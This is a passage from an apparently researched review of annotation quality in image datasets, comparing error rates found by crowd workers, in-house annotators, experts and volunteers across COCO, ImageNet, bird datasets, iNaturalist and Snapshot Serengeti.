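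Finally, at least 11 annotators said what was in each box or pressed a button marked "can't solve". They saw the proposed category first, which can bias people towards accepting it. Their votes gave each object a soft label, such as 80% "car" and 20% "van". Doubtful objects received more votes, up to 44. An object entered the main count only if one category had more than half the votes.

The search was slower than COCO's own. An annotator needed an average of 2.5 seconds to check a COCO image for one category, so three people checking for 80 categories would take about ten minutes per image. COCO's makers reported about 30,000 hours for their first two steps, or about five and a half minutes per image. Penquitt and colleagues also had experts look for missed objects after the boxes were in place, though for COCO and Cityscapes the experts checked only selected images.

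To measure what was still missing, three experts divided up a sample of images and counted every visible object. The sample had 600 images from each dataset, except Cityscapes, for which it included all 500 validation images. The table gives the share of objects missing before and after the re-annotation. Its last column includes only large, clear objects, as a percentage of all the original labels.

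| Dataset | Original annotators | Change in number of objects | Missing before | Missing after | Large, clear objects missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO | Crowd workers | +40.0% | 13.1% | 6.1% | 7.3% |
| Pascal VOC | In-house | +8.6% | 18.6% | 9.3% | 2.4% |
| Cityscapes | In-house | +5.1% | 11.1% | 3.8% | 3.6% |
| KITTI | Hired for the project | +60.0% | 41.5% | 11.6% | 2.4% |

Only one expert looked at each image, so the count leaves out anything that expert missed, and the true rates are probably somewhat higher.

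The two figures for COCO are inconsistent. If the original labels had missed only 13.1% of the objects, a perfect re-annotation could have added at most about 15% more labels, but this one added 40%. The experts counted about 7.8 objects per image, while the new labels average 10.3. The experts probably did not count every item in the dense piles that COCO treats as crowds, whereas the re-annotators marked each one.

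The categories that grew most support this explanation. The number of labelled carrots in COCO rose by 450%, apples by 396% and books by 177%, because the new annotators boxed every carrot in a heap and every book on a shelf. The number of people rose by 52%. The numbers of cats and dogs, which seldom appear in heaps, hardly changed. Some categories shrank, with televisions down by 40% and stop signs by 31%, partly because the annotators rejected doubtful labels. The changes in the table therefore combine additions with removals.

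The second search also missed objects. COCO had 3,057 original boxes with no counterpart in the new labels. Experts reviewed each one and judged that two thirds marked a real object that belonged in the dataset. In Pascal VOC, 95% of such boxes did. After Penquitt and colleagues restored the ones that also passed a vote on their category, COCO's miss rate fell from 6.1% to 3.6% and Pascal VOC's from 9.3% to 7.2%. The two searches, done years apart by different people, had missed partly different objects, so combining their labels worked better than replacing the old ones with the new.

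Annotators may also search less thoroughly when an image already has boxes on it. For the Cityscapes training images, annotators saw the original boxes and only added to them, while for the validation images they started from scratch. Missing objects came to 7.6% of the original labels in the training images and 12.2% in the validation images. The two sets contain different images, so this comparison is only weak evidence. The possible effect matters because starting from existing labels is a common way to save money.

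### Counting only large, clear objects

Many of the added objects would make little difference to most users. Two careful people might disagree about whether to box a car 12 pixels high on the horizon. Penquitt and colleagues therefore made a second count, in which an object had to be at least 40 pixels high and at least 80% of the annotators' votes had to agree on its category.

Counting only large objects reduces the number of missing boxes on COCO from 16,219 to 2,685, or from 44% of the original labels to 7.3%. The percentage falls from 57% to 2.4% on KITTI, from 12% to 2.4% on Pascal VOC, and from 8.4% to 3.6% on Cityscapes. The lower percentages divide the large missing objects by all the original labels, including those on small objects, so the share missing among large objects alone is probably higher.

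The stricter count also changes which kind of error is most common. When every object counts, missing objects are the main source of label errors in all four datasets, as Penquitt and colleagues conclude. Among large, clear objects, badly placed boxes outnumber missing ones on COCO (9.5% against 7.3%), KITTI (5.5% against 2.4%) and Pascal VOC (4.1% against 2.4%). Only Cityscapes has more missing boxes than misplaced ones. Wrong categories are rare on either count, at no more than 2.6% of the original labels.

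### What the four datasets reveal about workforces

Crowd workers labelled only one of the four original datasets. Everingham, Eslami and colleagues write in *The Pascal Visual Object Classes Challenge* that they had hoped to use Mechanical Turk for most or all of the work on Pascal VOC, but could not get good enough boxes from it. They instead asked crowd workers only whether a category was present, and used the answers to choose a balanced set of images. Trained annotators then drew the boxes in sessions of three to five days. A different annotator checked each image, and the team posted common errors on a shared noticeboard without naming who made them. Checking eventually took about half of the annotators' time.

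*The Cityscapes Dataset for Semantic Urban Scene Understanding* (2016) also describes in-house work. The annotators outlined everything in each street scene, which took more than an hour and a half per image, including quality control. In one check against quicker, coarser outlines of the same images, 97% of the coarsely labelled pixels had the same category in both. This check covers only labelled pixels, so it cannot reveal a bicycle that nobody outlined. Bicycles were the main gap, and the re-annotation raised their number in the validation images by 59%, although some of the extra ones had been part of a group label.

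In *Are we ready for Autonomous Driving?*, Geiger, Lenz and Urtasun (2012) hired 22 annotators to label the objects in KITTI. They stress that, unlike most datasets of the time, KITTI did not rely on online crowdsourcing for its bounding boxes. They used Mechanical Turk only to record how much of each object was hidden. The annotators worked on a three-dimensional view built from laser measurements, with the camera image alongside.

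That method largely explains KITTI's miss rate of 41.5%. Objects far from the laser scanner were hard to label, so KITTI has "don't care" regions, where annotators labelled nothing and scorers ignore a model's detections. About 71% of the missing boxes lie in these regions. Outside them, missing boxes amount to 17% of the original labels, and large, clear ones to 1%. The annotators' priorities may explain some of the rest. *Vision meets Robotics* reports that the labelling concentrated on cars and pedestrians, and the re-annotation found more than four times as many seated people as the original labels had, though most of the objects it added were cars.

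These figures can't show whether crowd workers or in-house annotators miss more objects, because the two measures rank the datasets differently. By miss rate, COCO, which crowd workers labelled, falls between Cityscapes and Pascal VOC, which in-house annotators labelled (13.1%, against 11.1% and 18.6%). On the stricter count, COCO's missing share is about twice that of Cityscapes and three times that of Pascal VOC.

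Neither reading is reliable, because the annotation jobs were too different. COCO's workers had to look for 80 kinds of object, Pascal VOC's annotators for 20, and the re-annotation of the street scenes covered only seven or eight. COCO had eight people search each image, while Pascal VOC had one annotator and a checker. The datasets also had different rules about groups and distant objects. Penquitt and colleagues found no explicit labelling rules for COCO and KITTI and wrote their own after studying the existing labels, so some objects counted as missing may reflect a different rule. The surgical instrument test is much better evidence about who finds more, because professionals and crowd workers outlined the same frames under the same instructions.

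The re-annotation shows that in-house labels can be incomplete and that crowdsourced work can improve on them. Its annotators, who did one small task at a time, halved the miss rate on Pascal VOC and cut it by two thirds on Cityscapes. An open marketplace might not achieve the same gains. The annotators came from a single provider that charged by the hour, which makes them more like professional annotators than strangers paid by the task, and some of the improvement came from experts who searched for missed objects afterwards.

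### A professional revision of COCO's labels

The annotation company Sama had earlier revised COCO on a much larger scale. Zimmermann, Szeto and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking a Benchmark*, describe the result, Sama-COCO, which covers all 123,287 training and validation images. Up to 500 annotators worked on it at once over several months. They saw COCO's existing labels and could keep, change or delete them. QA specialists inspected every submission and sent back any that did not meet their standards.

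The annotators were instructed to outline objects tightly and to favour labelling individual objects over crowds. After a certain number of objects of one kind, they could mark the rest as a crowd, but the company varied that number during the project to balance cost, time and quality. Crowds of the same size might therefore have more separate outlines in some images than in others.

Sama-COCO has more labelled objects than COCO in 47 of the 80 categories, and the increase is especially large for people. Its outlines have almost twice as many corner points. It has fewer large objects and more small and medium ones because annotators labelled the members of big clusters separately. It also has more crowd regions, partly because they split large crowds into smaller ones. The higher counts therefore include both objects that COCO's workers missed and objects they had labelled as part of a group.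 Zimmermann and colleagues did not measure how many objects either version misses, so the higher counts cannot be used to measure how much more thorough the professionals were.

Sama-COCO's annotators were told to ignore objects smaller than 10 by 10 pixels. Some took this to mean that they should delete COCO's existing labels for such objects, while others left those labels in place. As a result, Sama-COCO has far fewer very small objects than COCO, and whether a tiny object kept its label depended partly on which annotator worked on the image. Every submission was reviewed, but the inconsistency remained. Telling annotators what to do with existing labels would probably have prevented it.

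Zimmermann and colleagues then trained the same type of object detector on each version and tested both detectors against both versions' validation labels. They scored the detectors by average precision, which combines precision and recall over a range of IoU thresholds and has a maximum of 100.

| Labels used for training | Labels used for testing | Boxes | Outlines |
|---|---|---|---|
| COCO | COCO | 40.3 | 37.2 |
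| Sama-COCO | COCO | 38.4 | 34.9 |
| COCO | Sama-COCO | 39.1 | 36.5 |
| Sama-COCO | Sama-COCO | 40.9 | 38.9 |

Each detector beat the other by about two points on the labels that matched its training. The detectors seem to have learned the habits of their annotators. For example, Sama's annotators, unlike COCO's, cut a tie out of the outline of the man wearing it. If the professional labels were simply a cleaner version of the crowd's, the detector trained on them might have won both tests. Zimmermann and colleagues, who all worked for Sama, say that neither dataset is better.

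They also scored the two sets of labels against each other, as if one set were a detector's output. COCO's boxes had an average precision of 47.0 against Sama-COCO's, and Sama-COCO's had 48.3 against COCO's. Even with a loose IoU threshold of 0.5, the scores were only 62 and 64. These scores exaggerate the disagreement, because average precision normally rewards a detector for ranking its most confident boxes first, and labels have no confidence scores to rank by. Much of the disagreement is still real, since a detector that reproduced one set perfectly would lose points on the other for every object that only one group of annotators had labelled.

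## How many category labels are wrong in crowd-labelled datasets?

About 12% of the labels in ImageNet's validation set are wrong, according to the most thorough check so far. Fewer than 1% are wrong in CIFAR-10, which has only ten categories. Wrong categories were also rare in the detection datasets that Penquitt and colleagues re-annotated, but those have at most 80 categories. The usual version of ImageNet has 1,000, including 24 breeds of terrier. Estimates of ImageNet's error rate have ranged from 0.3% to about 20%, largely because researchers asked annotators different questions and counted different things as errors.

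### A search query chose the label

Deng, Dong and colleagues (2009) took the categories for *ImageNet* from WordNet, a database that arranges English words by meaning. They searched for each category's synonyms on several image search engines, often adding a broader term, so that they searched for "whippet" and also "whippet dog". They repeated the searches in Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and Italian. This produced more than 10,000 candidate images per category on average, but only about 10% of image search results at the time showed the intended category.

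Workers on Mechanical Turk then filtered the results. Each worker saw a set of images with the definition of one category and a link to Wikipedia, and selected the images that contained an object in that category. The instructions encouraged workers to accept an image even if the object was partly hidden or surrounded by other things.

The number of votes per image depended on the category. For each category, Deng and colleagues first had at least ten workers vote on a sample of images, and used those votes to estimate how far to trust smaller numbers of votes. A single "yes" meant an 85% chance that an image showed a cat, but only a 69% chance that it showed a Burmese cat. Three "yes" votes out of three raised the chances to 99% and 90%. Workers kept voting on each remaining image until the estimated chance reached a set threshold. Extra votes help much less when most workers mistake another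 breed for a Burmese, because the estimates come from workers' votes.

Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues built the 1,000-category version of ImageNet for an annual competition and describe it in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014). Each image has one label. Because the organisers keep the test labels secret, researchers usually test their models on the 50,000 validation images, and most relabelling projects have used those images too.

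Workers could only confirm or reject the category used to search for the image, so each image has one label even when it shows several things. More than three quarters of the images that show a desktop computer also show a monitor, a keyboard and a desk, all of which are ImageNet categories.

### Workers accept look-alikes when they see one category at a time

The yes-or-no question also led ImageNet's workers to accept labels for similar but wrong categories, because they did not know what the other categories were. "Quill" seems a reasonable label for a picture of something feathery until the worker learns that "feather boa" is another option.

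In *From ImageNet to Image Classification*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2020) collected about 14 possible categories for each of 10,000 validation images, consisting of the original label and the predictions of ten models. Crowd workers then judged each category separately, as in the original task. For nearly 40% of the images, they accepted another category at least as often as the original label. Some of these images show several objects, but workers often accepted many categories even when they saw only one object.

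A new group of crowd workers then saw the most popular categories for each image side by side and chose one for each object. Together they chose far fewer categories for the main object. The limit of one choice per object explains some of the drop, but confused workers would still have spread their choices over many categories. Much of the earlier confusion therefore came from the question rather than the workers, who were untrained in both cases.

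More than a fifth of the images (2,156) contained objects from at least two ImageNet categories. In 650 of these, most workers thought the main object was not the labelled one. For example, the most prominent thing in some pictures labelled "pickelhaube" (a spiked German helmet) is a military uniform.

### Early estimates

ImageNet's makers found almost no errors in its labels. Deng and colleagues had an independent group check images from a random sample of categories, and the group judged 99.7% of the labels correct. Russakovsky and colleagues later checked 1,500 test images and found five errors, also a rate of 0.3%. The checkers probably answered the same question as the original workers, whether the image contained the labelled category. If so, a look-alike that fooled the workers could easily have fooled the checkers too.

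Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues (2020), in *Are we done with ImageNet?*, asked people to compare several possible categories for an image. Six models proposed categories for each validation image, which had an average of 7.4 including the original label. If all the models agreed with the original label, the researchers kept it without a human check. Five crowd workers judged each of the remaining 24,889 images. They saw up to eight proposals at a time and answered "yes" or "no" only if they were 95% sure, and "maybe" otherwise. For animals, the original label counted as a sixth vote, because non-experts find many species hard to identify.

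The new labels, called ReaL, cover 46,837 images, and the original label is among the accepted ones for 90% of these. The other 3,163 images had no accepted category, so Beyer and colleagues discarded them. The error rate of the original labels is therefore 10% if those images are left out and 15.7% if they count as errors.

Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, checked ten well-known datasets of images, text and sound. Software flagged suspicious labels, and five Mechanical Turk workers reviewed each one, or a sample of them in the two largest datasets. The workers saw the original label and the software's alternative, with example pictures of each category, and could choose either, both or neither. A label counted as an error unless at least three workers chose it alone. The average error rate was 3.3%. The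 rates for the six image datasets were:

| Dataset | Source of the labels | Errors found |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | People copied digits that a form told them to write | 0.15% |
| CIFAR-10 | Web search, then people removed mismatches | 0.54% |
| Caltech-256 | Web search, then four people rated the images | 1.54% |
| ImageNet | Web search, then crowd workers confirmed the category | 5.83% |
| CIFAR-100 | Same as CIFAR-10 | 5.85% |
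| QuickDraw | Players of a game drew a given word | 10.12% |

Most of these datasets did not get their labels from a crowd marketplace, so the average of 3.3% is not an error rate for crowdsourcing. The rates are minimums, because the workers reviewed only labels that the software had flagged.

Expert reviewers examined 1,934 ImageNet images, about half of which the software had not flagged, to find out what it had missed. They looked up unfamiliar categories and spent an average of 67 seconds on each label, compared with 5 seconds for the crowd workers. They found problems with 16% of the unflagged images, so Northcutt and colleagues concluded that ImageNet's true error rate was closer to 20% than to 6%.

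However, the 20% includes many labels that are correct but incomplete. For 9.1% of the unflagged images, the experts chose "both", meaning that the original label and the alternative were both right. They rejected the original label for only 6.9%. If only rejected labels count as errors, the experts' results imply an error rate of about 9% for the whole validation set, including the flagged images.

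### Seven trained annotators relabel every image

In August 2026, a team at the Czech Technical University in Prague released ReImageNet, a new set of labels for all 50,000 validation images. *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* describes how seven in-house annotators made the labels. They were aged 16 to 50, and their education ranged from high school to university. They were not domain experts, though some knew a lot about dogs, cars or geology. One lead annotator stayed for the whole project.

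The annotators first studied categories earlier research had found troublesome. Some contain others, as "tub" contains "bathtub", and some are near-synonyms, such as "laptop" and "notebook". The annotators then practised on categories the researchers had chosen for their difficulty. Anyone whose work fell below a set standard received feedback and more practice before another review.

The team sorted the 1,000 categories by meaning into 97 groups and matched groups to annotators' interests where possible. The median group had seven categories, and the largest, birds, had 59.

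Before labelling a group, an annotator looked through the images in each category, consulted references such as Wikipedia and iNaturalist (a website of wildlife photographs with expert-verified identifications), and wrote a working definition. ImageNet's makers had instead started with a definition and looked for images to match, but the images they collected were sometimes very different from what it described. For example, WordNet defines "ear, spike" as part of a cereal plant, but most of the images show corn on the cob and other forms of corn. In such cases the team preferred to change the category's name or definition rather than discard the images. This probably makes ReImageNet's error rate lower than it would be under the definitions given to the crowd workers.

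The annotators then drew a box around each object, with suggestions from AI models. The researchers occasionally gave several annotators the same images without telling them, and compared the results. Annotators who did poorly received feedback and revised their work.

The researchers had expected to settle the rules before labelling started, but these comparisons and the annotators' questions in a group chat kept revealing cases that the rules did not cover. At first, annotators had to mark every visible object. In a photograph of a fountain, that included the socks and T-shirts of tiny figures. Annotators could recognise these items only by zooming in and guessing from context. The labels therefore depended on how hard each annotator looked, so the team limited the task to objects that people notice immediately. It also added tags to settle recurring questions, such as whether a toy gun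 counts as a gun or a face in a mirror counts as a face.

These changes meant that annotators had labelled different images under different rules. They are now going through the images again with the final rules, and the team expects only minor corrections. The current results are:

| Categories found in the image | Images | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Only the original label | 28,685 | 57.4% |
| The original label and others | 15,279 | 30.6% |
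| One category, not the original label | 2,763 | 5.5% |
| Several categories, none of them the original label | 1,387 | 2.8% |
| No ImageNet category | 1,886 | 3.8% |

The original label is wrong for the 6,036 images in the last three rows, or about 12%. Several labels are valid for 33.3% of the images, but the original label is one of them in more than 90% of those cases.

ReImageNet also has errors. Its annotators changed one label from "Saharan horned viper" to "sidewinder" after tracing the photograph to a wildlife biologist in Utah. The two snakes look almost identical to a non-expert, and the annotators could not trace the source of every animal photograph. A mistaken definition would also affect every image in its category.

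### Why the estimates differ

Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, compared ReImageNet with ReaL. After setting aside the 2% of images for which ReImageNet's annotators were unsure, Guo found that 11.1% of the original labels were wrong under ReImageNet and 15.7% under ReaL. The two agree on whether the original label is right for 86% of the images:

| | Right under ReaL | Wrong under ReaL |
|---|---|---|
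| Right under ReImageNet | 39,054 | 4,448 |
| Wrong under ReImageNet | 2,402 | 3,008 |

Two relabellings with these error rates would agree on about 77% of images by chance, so Cohen's kappa is only 0.39. The two relabellings agree much more closely on how many labels are wrong than on which ones. Both reject the original label for about 6% of the images, and at least one rejects it for about 20%.

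Guo attributes ReaL's higher error rate mainly to the 6% of images for which its workers accepted none of the proposed categories. Guo counts the original labels of those images as wrong, but some of the workers may simply have been unsure. ReImageNet's annotators had no time limit per image and could look up what they did not know.

Other differences may explain why ReImageNet rejects 2,402 labels that ReaL accepts. Beyer and colleagues did not check images on which all their models agreed with the original label. Models trained on ImageNet can learn its mistakes, so some of those unchecked labels may be wrong. For animals, Beyer and colleagues also counted the original label as a vote, while ReImageNet's annotators looked up the species.

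Estimates of the share of images that need several labels vary even more: 14.9% in ReaL, 21.6% in the study by Tsipras and colleagues, and 33.3% in ReImageNet. The ReImageNet team attributes its high figure to its original rule of marking everything visible.

### CIFAR-10 has far fewer errors

CIFAR-10's makers also searched the web for each category and had people remove the images that did not match. But it has only ten categories, such as "cat" and "truck", and the makers wanted images with one prominent object. Other researchers later created the CIFAR-10H dataset by collecting about 50 human votes on each of CIFAR-10's 10,000 test images. Guo counts a label as wrong if the most common vote is for another category, which happens for 0.8% of the images. This is close to the minimum of 0.54% that Northcutt and colleagues found by a different method.

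A majority vote is a more reasonable reference for CIFAR-10 than for terrier breeds, because nearly everyone can tell a cat from a truck. The majority may still sometimes be wrong, because CIFAR-10 images are only 32 pixels wide and some are hard to make out.

CIFAR-100 shows how much the choice of categories can affect the error rate. Its images are as small as those in CIFAR-10 and its makers used the same procedure, but it has 100 categories instead of 10. Northcutt and colleagues found errors in 5.85% of its test labels, more than ten times the rate for CIFAR-10.

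### How much of the problem is the crowd?

*Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* attributes ImageNet's faults largely to its use of "minimally trained crowd workers". That is too harsh on the workers, who removed nearly all the bad search results. If 10% of the candidate images were originally right and 88% of the remaining labels are right, the workers must have rejected more than 98% of the wrong candidates. This estimate is rough because the 10% is a general figure for search engines of the time. The 98% also describes the workers' pooled votes, not individual accuracy.

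The workers were also not responsible for the missing labels. In the 30.6% of images where the original label is right but incomplete, they answered the yes-or-no question correctly and had no way to add other labels. Professional annotators given the same task would have left out the same labels.

Crowd workers are partly to blame for wrong labels, because they could have rejected the images. But they do better when they can compare categories. On the flagged ImageNet images that both crowd workers and experts reviewed, the crowd workers who saw two categories with example pictures found errors in 42%. The experts found errors in 41% and took 13 times as long.

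The crowd workers were worse than the experts at recognising when neither category fitted. They chose "neither" for 6.4% of these images, compared with 10.6% for the experts, and accepted the software's alternative more often. For example, they changed the label of a camel spider picture from "tick" to "scorpion", but a camel spider is neither. Better questions reduce confusion between categories, but they can't fully make up for workers' lack of knowledge.

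Nobody has given ImageNet's original labelling task to professional or in-house annotators, so it is unknown how many of its wrong labels a better workforce would have prevented. ReImageNet can't show this either, because its annotators had more training than the crowd workers but also a different task, more time, revised definitions and suggestions from AI models.

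## Do unpaid enthusiasts label specialised subjects better?

Experienced birders identify species far more accurately than crowd workers do. In a test on easily confused birds, one birder's answer was more reliable than the combined answers of ten Mechanical Turk workers. Birders have no advantage on tasks that need no knowledge of birds, such as marking the position of a beak. Enthusiasts also had no advantage in a project on factory smoke, where a short tutorial could teach the task. Fans have added an enormous number of tags to illustrations, but nobody appears to have compared their work with that of paid labellers.

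### Birders against crowd workers

Van Horn, Branson and colleagues (2015), in *Building a bird recognition app and large scale dataset with citizen scientists*, ran the bird test while making NABirds with the Cornell Lab of Ornithology. The dataset contains 48,562 photographs of North American birds. Birders supplied the photographs, the Lab's experts sorted them into 555 categories, and volunteers and crowd workers marked 11 body parts on each bird. The experts split a species into several categories if its sexes, ages or plumages look different, so two species of hawk became six categories. Someone who did not know birds would probably not have thought of these divisions.

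Birders and crowd workers took the same online quizzes, each of which asked them to name the species in ten photographs of either sparrows or shorebirds. There were 37 possible answers for sparrows and 32 for shorebirds, so random guessing would be right about 3% of the time. To make the task feasible for crowd workers, the researchers let everyone browse a gallery of pictures of each possible species. They recruited the birders through the Facebook page of eBird, a website where birders record their sightings.

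Crowd workers made two to four times as many errors as birders. They were also slower, taking a median of about 19 seconds per image against 8 for the birders, who probably needed the galleries less. Combining the crowd's answers did not make them as accurate as the birders'. With 37 possible species, the majority vote of ten workers was still wrong for more than 30% of the images.

Voting had worked much better in Nowak and Rüger's study of everyday photographs, where it removed most of the disagreement between individual workers. Those workers knew what snow and plants look like, so many of their errors were probably slips that others did not repeat. Few people can tell 37 kinds of sparrow apart, and those who can't tend to confuse the same ones. Van Horn and colleagues used a simple majority vote. They accept that a more sophisticated method might have helped, but doubt that it could have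 closed so large a gap.

The birders differed from typical volunteers in that they followed a page for people who record what they see and chose to take an identification quiz. Van Horn and colleagues call them "citizen scientist experts" and distinguish them from the larger group of enthusiasts who want to help but may not be able to name a difficult species. The result is good evidence for recruiting skilled amateurs but weaker evidence about people who merely like birds.

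The researchers used the Lab's Facebook page to give the larger group of volunteers an easier task, which was to click on the 11 body parts of a bird or say that a part was hidden. They gave crowd workers the same task. The two groups were equally accurate, and the crowd workers tended to be faster. If volunteers were more careful than paid workers, they should have done better here too, so their advantage in identifying species seems to come from knowledge.

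Volunteers cost nothing per label, but a requester has less control over when they work. Many birders took part when the researchers first posted the quiz, but participation soon fell. Mechanical Turk produced more labels per hour because it had more people. Van Horn and colleagues still think that volunteers could label about 100,000 images in around a week for a subject as popular as birds. More than 500 volunteers worked on NABirds. Few subjects have as many enthusiasts, and the researchers needed to reach birders through an institution they already trusted.

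### Experts check the crowd's animal labels

Crowd-labelled bird datasets have fewer errors than the quiz suggests. Experts from the Cornell Lab went through CUB-200-2011, a popular dataset of 200 bird species with about 60 images each, and found 494 wrong labels, or about 4.4%. Of the mislabelled images, 252 showed a bird that was not one of the 200 species, and the other 242 showed a different species in the dataset.

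CUB's makers searched the photo-sharing site Flickr for each bird species and had crowd workers vote on whether the results matched, so the names came from the photographers rather than the workers. Experts checked all the unfiltered search results for 40 of the species and found that about 81% showed the correct bird. Much of the knowledge in CUB's crowdsourced labels therefore came from unpaid photographers.

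The workers removed most of the wrong pictures, but they also rejected an average of 11.6% of the correct images of each species, and these tended to be the difficult ones. A dataset filtered this way has fewer errors than the raw search results, but it makes birds look easier to identify than they are.

Van Horn and colleagues put the error rate at 4% or more for ImageNet's birds as well, on thinner evidence. They give counts for nine of its 59 bird categories:

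| ImageNet category | Wrong training images | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Kite | 260 of 1,294 | 20.1% |
| Albatross | 92 of 1,300 | 7.1% |
| Dowitcher | 70 of 1,298 | 5.4% |
| Ruffed grouse | 69 of 1,300 | 5.3% |
| Partridge | 55 of 1,300 | 4.2% |
| Prairie chicken | 52 of 1,300 | 4.0% |
| Quail | 19 of 1,300 | 1.5% |
| Magpie | 11 of 1,300 | 0.8% |
| Ptarmigan | 5 of 1,300 | 0.4% |

The nine categories together have an error rate of 5.4%, or 3.6% without "kite". For the rest of ImageNet's birds, the researchers relied on their general impression that the labels were no better than CUB's.

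For a later audit, *Bugs in the Data*, Luccioni and Rolnick (2022) recruited 20 experts to check the 13,450 validation images in all 269 of ImageNet's wild animal categories. Each expert had at least a graduate education in the relevant field or similar expertise. For example, two primate biologists and a zookeeper checked the primates. The experts found that 12.3% of the images were wrongly labelled.

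That is close to the 12% that ReImageNet's annotators found across all of ImageNet's categories, so wild animals as a whole are not unusually bad. The differences between kinds of animal are much larger. Birds had the lowest error rate, at 7%, and reptiles the highest, at 27%. In 16 categories, at least half the images were wrong. The worst were:

| Category | Wrong images |
|---|---|
| Black-footed ferret | 98% |
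| Rock crab | 96% |
| Tailed frog | 96% |
| Kit fox | 92% |
| Goldfinch | 90% |

Some of these errors arise because a common animal resembles a rare one. The black-footed ferret is endangered and active at night, so few people have photographed it. Nearly all the images with that label show pet ferrets, mostly indoors. In other cases, people confused animals that look alike. Of the images labelled "crane", 22% show herons or egrets, and 60% of those labelled "centipede" show something else, mostly millipedes or furry caterpillars.

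Luccioni and Rolnick think inexperience is probably the main cause of the errors. In their account, the photographer first gave the picture a wrong description, so it came up in the wrong search, and the crowd workers then failed to notice the mistake. This would fit the low error rate for birds, since many people who photograph birds can identify them. The audit cannot prove this explanation, however, because nobody with more knowledge labelled the same search results.

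Some of the errors come from the categories themselves. The experts found 11.5% of them unclear and 11.9% overlapping. One category is called "hognose snake, puff adder, sand viper", although "hognose snake" and "sand viper" are names for different species. Meerkats are a kind of mongoose, but "meerkat" and "mongoose" are separate categories. "Kite" refers to different birds in different parts of the world, which may help to explain its high error rate in the earlier count. More careful labelling by birders would not have solved these problems, though birders could have pointed them out before the labelling began.

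### How accurate are identifications on iNaturalist?

iNaturalist is a website and app where people upload photographs of wild plants, animals and fungi, and other users identify them. Computer vision researchers have used its pictures to build large datasets of species. Callaghan, Campbell and colleagues (2026), in *Guidelines and best practices for the scientific use of global iNaturalist data*, explain how a record becomes "Research Grade". It must have details such as a date and a location, and at least two people must have suggested an identification. More than two thirds of the suggestions must then agree on the species. Three out of four is enough, but two out of three is not. Anyone can identify records, and an expert's opinion counts no more than a beginner's, although most of the people who do this work are experienced.

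iNaturalist checks the results by drawing a random sample of records and asking users with a history of identifying such organisms to look at them. As iNaturalist explains, it assumes that these validators are right and sorts the earlier identifications into correct, incorrect and uncertain. iNaturalist's *We estimate the accuracy of Research Grade observations to be 95% correct* covers the first round, with 1,000 records. In the second round, iNaturalist (2024) put the accuracy of Research Grade records at 97%, and that of records still waiting for enough agreement at 79%. It then increased the sample to 10,000, and more than 2,750 validators took part. iNaturalist (2024) again arrived at 95% for Research Grade. A fourth round in May 2024 gave the same figure, according to iNaturalist's *Observation Accuracy Experiment v0.4 is Underway* (2024).

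For a more recent round, Callaghan and colleagues, two of whom work for iNaturalist, report that 1% of Research Grade records were wrong and another 8% were uncertain. The true accuracy could therefore be anywhere from 91% to 99%, depending on how many of the uncertain records are right, and many probably are. In *Accuracy Experiment*, a discussion on iNaturalist's forum, one user describes validators who confirmed only the genus of a good record because the subspecies was not their local one.

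Accuracy also varies widely around the average. In the third round, iNaturalist put accuracy above 90% for common plants, insects and birds from North America and Europe. Forum users who studied a round from early 2026 point out that accuracy was lowest for organisms with 100 or fewer records, and also below average for fungi. Much as with ImageNet's black-footed ferret, rare species are labelled less accurately because few people know them and most of the candidate images show something else.

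The validators come from the same community as the people they check, so both may share mistaken beliefs. A project on the plants of Western Australia also brought in experts who did not normally use iNaturalist. According to Botany One's *The wisdom of green thumbed crowds brings expertise to Western Australia*, its experts added more than 5,000 new Research Grade identifications and narrowed more than 2,400 vague ones to a species. Botany One considers this added precision as valuable as correcting mistakes.

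The experts could not cover every kind of plant equally well. One of the project's authors warns in the forum thread *The value of expert identification blitzes* that its overall results are unlikely to hold for genera such as *Acacia*, which are hard to identify from photographs. Few or no specialists in these genera were active on the site, so many records of these plants went unreviewed.

Some animals are even harder to identify from photographs. *iNaturalist as a tool in the study of tropical molluscs* describes slugs that specialists can identify only by dissecting them, and snails that they can identify only if the picture shows the opening of the shell. It also reports that the site's AI model suggests European or North American species for Brazilian animals, and that users then confirm these suggestions. When two users accept the same suggestion, their agreement is not independent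 evidence that the label is correct.

iNaturalist's accuracy looks much better than the 88% for ImageNet's wild animals, but the two figures measure different things. A record that nobody can identify never becomes Research Grade, whereas ImageNet's workers had no such way to set aside a difficult picture for someone more knowledgeable. iNaturalist's users can also see where and when the observer took a photograph, which rules out many species. The site's method is a combination of knowledgeable volunteers, extra information and a willingness to leave records unfinished, and no study separates the effects of the three.

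### Volunteers who did not know the animals

On Snapshot Serengeti, volunteers who may have known little about African wildlife also produced accurate labels. More than 28,000 of them classified 1.51 million images from motion-triggered cameras in Tanzania. According to *A generalized approach for producing, quantifying, and validating citizen science data* (Swanson, Kosmala and colleagues, 2016), they received no training or testing beyond a simple tutorial about the website. The volunteers chose from 48 species and groups of species, and beginners could narrow the list by features such as horn shape.

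An average of 27 people saw each image. The project stopped showing an image once its first five viewers had all said it was empty, or once ten people had named the same species. Otherwise, it collected up to 25 identifications, though some images later received more. The species with the most votes became the label.

Experts checked 3,829 randomly chosen images, and the volunteers' combined answer was right for 97.9% of them. Leaving out the 29 images that the experts could not identify raises this to 98.6%. Five votes per image were enough for an accuracy of about 90%.

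Swanson and colleagues made the reference in a way that slightly favours the volunteers. Two of the researchers rechecked images that an expert had marked as difficult or on which the expert and the volunteers disagreed, but they did not normally recheck images on which the expert and the volunteers agreed. Rechecking could therefore show that the volunteers had been right and the expert wrong, but it could rarely reveal an error that both had made. The analysis also left out the 6% of images in which volunteers typically reported more than one species.

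Voting worked here but failed in the sparrow quiz because most of the common animals here are easy to tell apart. The combined answers were right every time for giraffes and hippopotamuses, but only 70% of the time for jackals and 50% for aardwolves. Volunteers mostly confused species of similar size, shape and colour. Rare species were more often both missed and reported by mistake, which is a serious weakness for conservationists, who tend to be most interested in them.

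Counting was difficult for both experts and volunteers. When several experts looked at the same image, they agreed on the number of animals only 74% of the time. The volunteers' median count matched the expert's about as often (75%). Some volunteers seem to have counted only the animals in the foreground, while others counted the whole herd, so part of the disagreement was about which animals to count.

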